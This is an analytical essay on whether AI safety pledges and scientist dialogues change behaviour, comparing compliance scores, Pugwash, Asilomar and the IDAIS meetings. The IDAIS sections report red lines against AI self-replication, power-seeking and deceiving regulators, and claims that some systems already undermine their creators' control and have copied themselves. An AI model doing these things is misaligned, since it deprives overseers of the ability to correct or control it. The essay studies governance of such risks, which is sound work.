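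Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. By that standard, some famous agreements look shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels, when the United States was building no more of them anyway. The second agreement allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues cite a study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, which concluded that the treaty codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make. They also discuss a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, whose drafters reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping. Pollution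 increased, although others admired the plan as a success for expert networks.

Rules on oil tankers are an example of a deeper promise. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and left less room for cargo. Almost all owners installed them, because ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost about $20,000 a day. Since owners had strong reasons not to install the tanks, the agreement and its penalties almost certainly changed their behaviour.

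Depth is hard to measure, as Downs and colleagues admit. They suggest comparing a promise with the situation on the day of signing, or with the trend in the years before. Neither works well when circumstances change abruptly. For example, the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts, but the Soviet political system that would have been the counterfactual no longer existed.

Downs and colleagues show that high compliance is weak evidence of influence, but not that the agreements had none. They also don't object to shallow agreements in themselves. By the same logic, low compliance isn't always a sign of failure, because a government that half keeps a demanding promise may have changed more than one that fully keeps an easy one. The same caution applies to compliance scores for AI companies.

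### What G7 and G20 scores can show

The longest-running attempt to check summit promises is at the University of Toronto, where researchers have scored the G7 every year since 1996. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assesses 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. For each commitment, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. Volunteers decide the scores from public documents and news reports. The average was +0.61, which the researchers convert to 80%. The four previous summits listed in the report scored between 90% and 96%.

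Partial compliance counts as 50%, so an 80% score does not mean that members kept 80% of their promises. Of the 160 individual scores, 106 were full compliance, 45 were partial and nine were failures, so members fully kept about two-thirds of the promises assessed. For the G20, a larger and more varied group, the G20 Research Group reports an average of 70% on 13 commitments in its *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, and an all-time average of 71%.

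These scores help show whether and when governments acted, since only actions after the summit count. They can't show by themselves whether a government had already planned those actions. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which sets out the scoring rules, treats even a promise to continue past behaviour as a commitment, because it limits a government's freedom to change course. That is reasonable if the government was thinking of stopping. Otherwise, the government can get a full score without changing anything. One of the two AI promises scored after the 2025 summit was to "sustain" investment in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, and members scored 88% on it.

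Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% on AI commitments since 2018 and infers that governments keep their leaders' promises. The average is based on assessments of four commitments, from a list of 127 that includes some on quantum technology. One of the four, a 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", scored 100%, but it is hard to see how a G7 government could have failed to keep it. The 2018 promise, on retraining workers, required more and scored 75%. Four scores are too few to establish a pattern, and the 92% average is not evidence that summits make AI safer.

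The evidence is mixed on whether governments mostly keep the easy promises. A contributor to *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit in Évian, found that high compliance on development consistently came from low-cost actions within leaders' direct control. But Kokotsis, in the same volume, found slightly higher compliance with ambitious, strongly binding energy commitments than with weakly binding ones (86% against 81%). Toronto's manual rates how binding a promise is by its verb, counting "will" as strong and "agree" as weak, but a government can use a strong verb for something it was going to do anyway. An older Toronto scheme, in Juricevic's *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (2000), came closer to measuring how much a promise would change, because it separately scored whether each commitment maintained the status quo or changed it.

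Low scores are often more informative than high ones. In 2025 G7 leaders promised a roadmap for markets in critical minerals. A year later, five of the eight members scored 0, for partial compliance or work in progress, and the other three scored −1. Signing was not enough to make any member comply fully within the year.

### What evaluations of Track 2 talks have found

Unofficial dialogues produce fewer promises that can be checked, so evaluators have looked for changes in the participants or for ideas that reached official negotiations. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005), which has one of the stronger designs, compared people who had attended a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka with two control groups. A year later, participants still showed more empathy towards members of the other ethnic group, and gave more money than non-participants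 to help that group's poor children.

A donation is better evidence than a friendly answer to a questionnaire, because it costs the giver something. The study also has a comparison group and a delay long enough for good feeling to wear off. But it shows only that a meeting can change the people who attend it, not that it can change what a government does. A scientist may come home from a dialogue thinking better of her foreign colleagues but have no influence over the minister who decides policy.

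*Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009) examined that further step, which researchers call transfer. It compared four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives, on water and on Jerusalem. They relied mainly on working with influential people, and they affected the process of negotiation more than its outcome. Cuhadar observed successful transfer to an outcome only once, when the organisers had carried out their strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information and there was political will. That political will makes it harder to judge how much credit the dialogue deserves. If leaders already wanted a deal, the dialogue may have supplied its content but not the reason for it. That could still be valuable, since willing leaders need a workable agreement.

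Four initiatives are too few to give a success rate, and the wider literature doesn't supply one. In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) inventoried 79 Israeli-Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004 and interviewed 19 practitioners. The practitioners did little planning for how to pass ideas on. They shared beliefs about when ideas reach officials, but nobody had yet validated those beliefs. Çuhadar and Dayton note that most earlier studies described a single initiative or conflict. An exception, Ronald Fisher's comparison of nine conflicts, found that workshops of this kind often helped the wider peace effort. In *Tracking for peace*, de Vries and Maoz also say that researchers have rarely examined the political effect of these meetings. Their study draws on the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants, who can explain the obstacles but may not know what ministers read.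 Paffenholz (2023), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, describes effective transfers and obstacles in the Yemeni and Syrian wars, and includes an appendix on the difficulty of tracking transfers.

### When finding nothing means little

Much of that difficulty comes from secrecy. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy says Track 2 meetings almost always stay out of public view. Participants speak freely because nobody will quote them, and an official who borrows an idea from a rival's adviser has good reason not to say where he got it.

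When most records are secret, finding no trace of a dialogue's effect is only weak evidence that it didn't matter. Suppose a dialogue would leave a trace 95% of the time if it mattered, and a similar trace would exist 50% of the time if it didn't, but outsiders can see only one trace in ten. They would find nothing about 90% of the time if the dialogue mattered and 95% of the time if it didn't. If they started with a 20% estimate that the dialogue mattered, finding nothing would lower it only to about 19%. With open records, it would fall to about 2%.

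Delay has a similar effect. The *September 2022 News Brief* (2022) from the Arava Institute, an Israeli environmental centre, describes a dispute between the Palestinian Water Authority and Israel's Civil Administration over the route of a water pipeline in the West Bank. The institute says that its Track 2 forum mediated an agreement after four years, and that the Israelis issued a permit for 30 kilometres of pipe in July 2022. An evaluator who arrived in the third year would have found no agreement and no permit. The claim comes from the convener, so one of the two authorities needs to confirm it, but a sceptic can at least ask them about a dated permit.

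Organisers can't always blame secrecy or delay when a meeting has no visible results. If companies publicly promise to publish a document by a certain date, anyone can check whether they did, and a missing document counts heavily against the pledge. It is reasonable to wait longer for results from a private dialogue, but silence isn't evidence that it worked. If we initially put the chance that it changed behaviour at 20%, silence gives us no reason to raise that estimate.

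## Pugwash and Asilomar, the precedents most often cited

People who defend AI dialogues usually cite two older examples. The first is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and several others, and presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a similar exchange. The second is a 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, where biologists agreed on limits to their own experiments. AI researchers met at the same conference centre in 2017 to draw up a list of principles. The 1975 conference has a stronger claim than Pugwash to have changed behaviour, but largely for reasons that don't apply to AI companies.

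### Who met at Pugwash

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on the world's scientists to meet and discuss the danger of the hydrogen bomb. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village where the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting, had an estate. By 1962 the annual conference drew 175 people, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018).

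Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how the conferences worked. A small committee chose whom to invite. Participants circulated papers in advance, argued over them for three to five days, and agreed not to attribute anything to a named speaker. The organisers set aside private rooms for impromptu talks and arranged banquets, picnics and concerts. They published a statement after each conference, but they hoped most of their influence would come from participants quietly passing ideas to contacts in government.

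Those contacts were much better on the Soviet side. Moscow chose scientists it considered politically reliable, briefed them beforehand and debriefed them afterwards. Western founders such as the physicist Joseph Rotblat were outsiders whom their own governments distrusted. Soviet scientists had less freedom to criticise their government than Americans did, but more direct access to its leaders. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the main study of Pugwash's influence in Moscow, calls this the "paradox of state strength". After a 1960 conference in Moscow, Western governments also began to take an interest. Later participants included Henry Kissinger and President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

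Pugwash was never purely a Track 2 dialogue. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) reports that American participants sometimes kept in close touch with the White House, and that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of an arms control advisory board to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Critics called the organisation a communist front, and their suspicion was reasonable, since a delegate whose government has approved his views may only be repeating its line. But Moscow's efforts to control its delegation also gave Soviet officials a reason to find out what the Americans had told the delegates.

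### The test ban and the black boxes

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. British Pugwash (2025), the movement's British branch, says the conferences are widely credited with laying the foundation for this and other treaties. A ban on underground tests is difficult to verify because an explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. The Americans wanted to send inspectors, but the Soviets expected the inspectors to spy. By British Pugwash's account, American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 Pugwash meeting developed the idea of a "black box", a sealed set of seismic instruments that could monitor tremors remotely.

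The idea reached governments. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy offering three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. But American negotiators held out for seven inspections, and the two governments gave up on banning underground tests. American opponents of a ban had also claimed that the Soviets could weaken a test's seismic signal by a factor of 300 if they conducted it in a huge cavern. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* calls such claims exaggerated.

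So the treaty left out the only tests that the black boxes were meant to detect. The boxes may have affected the negotiations, but they can't explain the terms the governments signed.

Other causes explain the treaty better. Fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed the public, especially after a survey in St. Louis found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. In slides that Pugwash (2025) published, the physicist Frank von Hippel calls the agreement an environmental treaty, not an arms control one. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, which set up a hotline two months before they signed the treaty. From that October until the following August, the American editor Norman Cousins also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. His role is evidence that unofficial contact can help, though a trusted courier is very different from an annual conference.

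Pugwash may still have contributed less directly, because its scientists shared data on fallout when governments were playing down the danger. Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces* describes Evangelista's account of Khrushchev's changing approach to the test ban as powerful. Holden Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy literature review* (2019) reports that some people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties credited Pugwash directly. Their testimony is stronger evidence than an organiser's claim, though less so if they had attended the conferences themselves. Access to leaders wasn't always enough. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, begged Khrushchev to hold fewer high-yield tests, and Khrushchev ignored him.

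### The missile treaty

The case for Pugwash is stronger on missile defence. In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists came to think these defences would make both countries less safe. If one country could stop most of the other's missiles, the other would build more warheads, which was cheaper than building defences. Defences would also give each country a reason to strike first in a crisis, because it would then have to stop only a weak and uncoordinated retaliation.

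Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea of nuclear arms control to an American epistemic community, in Haas's sense, whose ideas the US government adopted. He likens Pugwash to a switchboard through which people made and kept connections. On his account, the conferences helped spread an idea that Americans had already worked out at home.

Rani Martin, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, checks each step of Evangelista's argument. The best-supported step is that Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the case against missile defence. Later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who had met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. Much of the persuading took place in these smaller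 meetings, but the participants had met through Pugwash. When Pugwash began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy.

Less is known about what the Soviet scientists then told their leaders. Several of them had personal or institutional links to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, but almost no records of direct appeals survive. Evangelista worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party and the Foreign Ministry, and particularly valued a 1972 report in which the head of the Soviet Pugwash group tried to justify continued government support. The report is useful evidence, but its author had good reason to exaggerate. Soviet leaders also seem to have been paying attention. In 1967 they noticed a disagreement at a Pugwash conference between a Soviet scientist who favoured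 limits on missile defence and a military official who opposed them. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a US-Soviet study group that had grown out of the conferences.

Soviet leaders could also have learned the argument from American officials. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected it. This fits the theory of cheap talk fairly well, since an American official has a more obvious motive than a Soviet physicist for telling Soviet leaders not to build defences. But Kosygin's refusal doesn't show that the physicists later persuaded him. By 1972 Soviet leaders may simply have decided that missile defence wouldn't work, in which case they could have gained an arms control success while giving up almost nothing.

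Rani Martin thinks this explanation is about as likely as Evangelista's, in which leaders still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists' argument to persuade them to give it up. If so, there is a roughly even chance that the scientists were essential, which is high for an unofficial dialogue but lower than the confident lists of treaties suggest. A reader of the study pointed out that the phrase "very large effects" in its conclusion sounds more certain than the evidence warrants. Rani Martin also chose Pugwash because it looked like a big success, to learn how much a Track 2 dialogue can achieve at best, so the case is weak evidence of what an ordinary one achieves.

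The treaty changed less than its reputation implies. It allowed each country two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, and neither had near-term plans for a system that could stop a full-scale attack. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly. The treaty was fairly shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. Its main benefit was probably to improve relations and make later negotiations easier. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

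Historians are more cautious than campaigners about Pugwash as a whole. Kubbig (1998) finds that the sources confirm its importance as a forum but also show its limits. Kraft and Sachse point out that Pugwash's leaders avoided putting sensitive matters on paper and that many government records remain classified, so some of the missing evidence may never turn up. The conferences were cheap. The American group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 for the year, or about $500,000 in 2019 dollars, and it usually had only half that.

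### How Asilomar turned into rules

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signatories promised to stop such work themselves, and nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. Their pause was evidence that they took the risks seriously, because a laboratory that waited could lose a discovery to one that didn't.

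Berg's group also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. They disagreed sharply, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed restrictions. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that an accident could lead to ruinous lawsuits and that others might regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and almost everyone voted for it the next morning.

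The statement matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Safe experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, riskier ones needed sealed facilities, and a few were to wait. The biologist Sydney Brenner also suggested using bacteria so weakened that they couldn't survive outside the laboratory. His suggestion made agreement much easier, because it gave researchers a way to resume work they would otherwise have had to give up. It took another team more than a year to breed a suitable strain.

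The NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which were stricter in places. They applied to institutions that received NIH funding, and scientists who broke them could lose their grants. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost part of his NIH funding after he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval.

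The Asilomar rules worked because the people who agreed to them ran the laboratories. If Berg decided not to do an experiment, nobody else at Stanford did it. Attendees also had a strong reason to settle on rules quickly, because they wanted to end the moratorium. The NIH could punish anyone who later broke the rules.

The conference's own effect is harder to judge. The NIH had set up its committee in October 1974, and a British government panel reported on the same experiments a month before Asilomar, so both countries would probably have adopted some controls without it. The conference most likely sped up the American rules, and it clearly shaped their content. The 1974 letter, which started the process, may have mattered more than the conference.

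Critics object that the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda and invited few people from outside molecular biology. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright has argued that treating the issue as one of laboratory safety let scientists keep control of it. The omission of weapons looks especially bad in hindsight because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time. But if the conference had also taken on weapons and human genetics, it would almost certainly not have agreed on anything in four days.

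The dangers the conference did address turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but much weaker evidence that their restraint prevented a disaster.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Some participants in AI dialogues have access to decision-makers. Bengio, for example, chairs a report that governments commissioned. If Evangelista's paradox applies to China, whose government kept tight political control of its Pugwash delegation, Chinese scientists may have more direct access to their leaders than Americans do. But the biologists at Asilomar hardly needed access, because they could stop the experiments themselves. A professor who signs a statement about frontier AI usually can't stop a training run. The people who could work for companies, and even a senior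 researcher there may not be able to overrule the chief executive.

Experts might also be able to remove a technical obstacle. At their 2024 meeting in Venice, the AI scientists whom Gardels describes called for research into methods that would let governments check each other's claims about AI systems while protecting secrets. Such methods would be AI's version of the black box, and would address the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified, that inspecting civilian AI can expose military AI. But a technical solution may not be enough. In the test ban talks, scientists offered a way to monitor underground explosions, and politicians still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Brenner's weakened bacteria succeeded partly because biologists could use them without waiting for a treaty. The scientists in Venice said nobody had yet developed the science needed to control advanced AI, so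 they had no equivalent to offer.

The most obvious thing AI lacks is a funder like the NIH. Private money pays for most frontier AI, so no public agency can enforce a consensus statement by threatening to withdraw grants. The NIH's power was also limited, since its guidelines didn't bind companies that took no NIH money. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to extend the guidelines to such companies but passed none. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. He may have been too pessimistic, since in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines compulsory for every laboratory within its limits, including private ones.

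## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are AI's closest equivalent to Pugwash. Bengio and his three co-founders convened the first at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Safe AI Forum, a small nonprofit, organises the dialogues. It began in 2023 as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and was independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board. Participants have signed a joint statement at every meeting. Chinese researchers have clearly borrowed some of the statements' wording, but there is much less evidence that anyone has acted differently because of them.

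| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration, audits and shutdown of dangerous systems |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Enforcement and verification |
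| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and loss of control |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

### From banning abilities to controlling access

Nineteen people signed the Ditchley statement, which CHAI, a research group based at Berkeley, released in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) the day before the Bletchley summit. Much of it is a general warning that AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades, but the signatories also asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require outside audits. They asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for "clear red lines" and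 the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but didn't say where the lines should be.

Five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 24 signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless humans approve and help;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- greatly help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
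- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Three of the five red lines in the Beijing statement prohibit an ability, so a model that could copy itself would cross one even if it had never done so. A year later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) cited the statement and reported that AI systems had copied themselves. The statement was not binding, so no developer had to withdraw a model.

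Power-seeking is harder to test for. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, supports red lines but says it is difficult to distinguish harmful power-seeking from gathering computing power for a harmless task. It adds that developers of today's language models probably can't prove that their systems will stay within a red line. The Beijing signatories had put the burden of proof on developers. Regulators would have had to block most frontier models if they had taken that literally, which may help explain why none did.

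The Venice meeting turned to enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on each state to set up an authority for AI emergencies and proposed an international body to bring these authorities together. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds below the red lines. A developer whose model crossed one of these thresholds would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, and independent experts might have to approve it before training could continue. To let governments check such claims, the signatories wanted research on audits, software records and monitoring mechanisms built into AI chips. They asked for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending, rather than the third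 of research budgets requested earlier. Futurism complained that the statement was relatively vague about the risks. The criticism is fair of the Venice text alone, but many of the same people had listed the dangers in Beijing six months earlier.

In Shanghai the scientists said that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, and for systems designed to be safe from the start. The behavior they reported as fact was close to the deception that the Beijing signatories had wanted to rule out.

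In the text that Tsinghua AIR published, the London signatories went further and said that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They asked developers to test such systems before release, delay release where necessary, give trusted defenders early access to repair flaws, and check the identity of people who use the most capable models. They no longer asked developers to avoid building such systems. On biology, they wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They also wanted developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A government could act on these requests more easily than on the Beijing red lines. But the requests are also a retreat, because the scientists were now proposing ways to manage abilities that many of them had said no AI system should have.

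### Where the red lines turned up

The clearest uptake of the dialogues' statements is at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI safety should improve as fast as AI capability. It takes its five red lines from the Beijing statement and adds "yellow lines" as early warnings. Its description of how these would work closely follows the Venice statement, which it cites. Models below the early-warning threshold need only basic testing, while those above it need much stricter checks. Two of the paper's four authors had signed the Venice statement.

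In July 2025 the laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that developers should add safeguards when a model nears a yellow line, and that crossing a red line can lead to limits on its development or release. The laboratory then tested frontier models for seven kinds of risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, although most were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

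The names of these lines probably came from the dialogues, but the mechanism predates them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023, a month before Ditchley. Yang and colleagues cite it, and the Venice signatories said they were building on such policies. Because Anthropic's policy came first, Western company policies are poor evidence that the dialogues had any influence. Google DeepMind published a framework two months after the Beijing meeting, but it could have followed Anthropic's example.

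Official speeches are weak evidence too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese officials' warnings about losing control of AI. In one, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. This was three months before the first dialogue, so officials could have made similar remarks later without the dialogues.

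The red lines circulated among people who work on policy. At the Seoul summit, two months after the Beijing meeting, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, called for an international consensus on red lines, according to a Concordia AI transcript. The World Economic Forum (2025) mentioned the Beijing statement in an article on AI red lines. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, goes further in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), claiming that the Ditchley and Beijing statements "have informed" official negotiations. That could mean that negotiators changed a draft because of the statements, or only that someone put the statements in their briefing papers. A draft that borrowed from the statements would show that they changed the text.

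### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 campaigners took the idea to the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton; and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as a company. The organisers cite the Beijing statement as one of the call's precedents, and many of the scientists who signed that statement also signed the call.

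The campaign won this wider support without endorsing any specific red line, so its signatories may have quite different limits in mind. The organisers say the same six areas of concern came up "independently" at each of their six workshops, but the agreement is less impressive because they convened the workshops themselves. At one workshop, a meeting of 76 experts in London, the specific red lines discussed did not have participants' full consensus, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The organisers also list Pope Francis's support for binding limits on AI among developments since the launch, although he died five months before it.

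With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement. In July Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital-rights group, was still asking the co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue to mention red lines in its official outcomes. The organisers had suggested a more modest goal for December of a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers that would open the way to negotiations. Either would be a real step, but governments would still have to decide what the red lines are.

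### The London forecast

In April 2026, the London signatories predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Outsiders can check this prediction, which has more than four months left.

The forecast will be hard to score even then, because the signatories did not say which capabilities would count. It would clearly be correct if investigators proved that a small criminal gang, with no expert help, had used AI to find an unknown software flaw and shut down a hospital or a power grid. But the forecast concerns access, and a gang could have access for months before it attacked anyone. Investigators might also never learn which model the attackers used, since a developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

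The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April, ten days before the London meeting, because the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. It remained uncertain how soon people whom no company had vetted would gain access to similar abilities.

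Open-weight models are the most obvious route. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai released one called GLM-5.3. The company was worried that people could use the model for harm, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate it, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest models still takes a lot of computing power and skill, which counts against the forecast as worded. But they also warn that a well-resourced group could remove a model's safeguards and share the result with amateurs. The forecast therefore looks plausible, though it is not yet confirmed.

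A forecast like this can also fail because people acted on it. If no gang has such capabilities by April 2027, the scientists may have been wrong, or companies may have restricted the right models in time. To tell whether the forecast prompted those restrictions, a researcher would need to know what the companies had planned before April 2026. Anthropic, at least, had acted before the scientists wrote the forecast.

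The signatories' main request has made less progress. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay, and to write those levels into a legal compact. No such compact exists. The US-China incident channel that the White House announced in September could help countries share information about threats, which the London statement also requested, but it doesn't set any capability levels. In July the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai also warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure. The chair may have had the London statement in mind, but Anthropic's announcement alone would have been enough reason for the warning. Anthropic's and Z.ai's restrictions resemble what the signatories asked for, but they are voluntary, and both companies can drop them for the next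 model.

### Whom the signatories speak for

One objection to the dialogues is that the same few people attend. IDAIS's published lists for the first four meetings contain 106 signatures from 58 people. At least six people signed all four statements, including Gleave and the Safe AI Forum's head, Fynn Heide, who both help to run the series. In Shanghai, 21 of the 32 signatories had signed before. Participants also meet elsewhere. For example, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who have both signed IDAIS statements, co-led the group behind *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for China's World Internet Conference.

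Repeat attendance is a problem if the statements are supposed to show what scientists in general believe. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there, according to Silicon UK, but the agreement is less remarkable because the organisers chose the guests. The organisers also want to build a shared understanding between Chinese and Western experts, and repeat attendance helps with that. American physicists took several meetings to change Soviet minds on missile defence. The Safe AI Forum also keeps up contact between the dialogues. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions that Heide took a delegation to Yao's college in Beijing a month before the London meeting.

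It is also unclear how far the Chinese signatories speak for Beijing. Some are close to the government, such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and two staff members of a state research academy who signed in Shanghai, but none signed on the government's behalf. The organisers have responded by taking the statements directly to officials. After the Beijing meeting, senior officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. That seems reasonable, since foreign scientists could hardly have held such a meeting in Beijing against the government's wishes. But officials can welcome a statement without intending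 to act on it.

The bigger gap may be in contact with the US government. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai, but no similar meeting with senior American officials at any of the first four dialogues. Experts need to convince both governments, so dialogues that reach mainly Chinese officials would do only part of what is needed.

The third objection is that the statements do not bind companies. A few company staff have signed, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the first four statements. The organisers would probably not dispute this objection, since participants have addressed governments from the start and said in London that voluntary commitments were not enough.

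### Two cases of possible influence

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and Z.ai's staged release are the most likely examples of changed conduct, so they are worth checking against the five tests.

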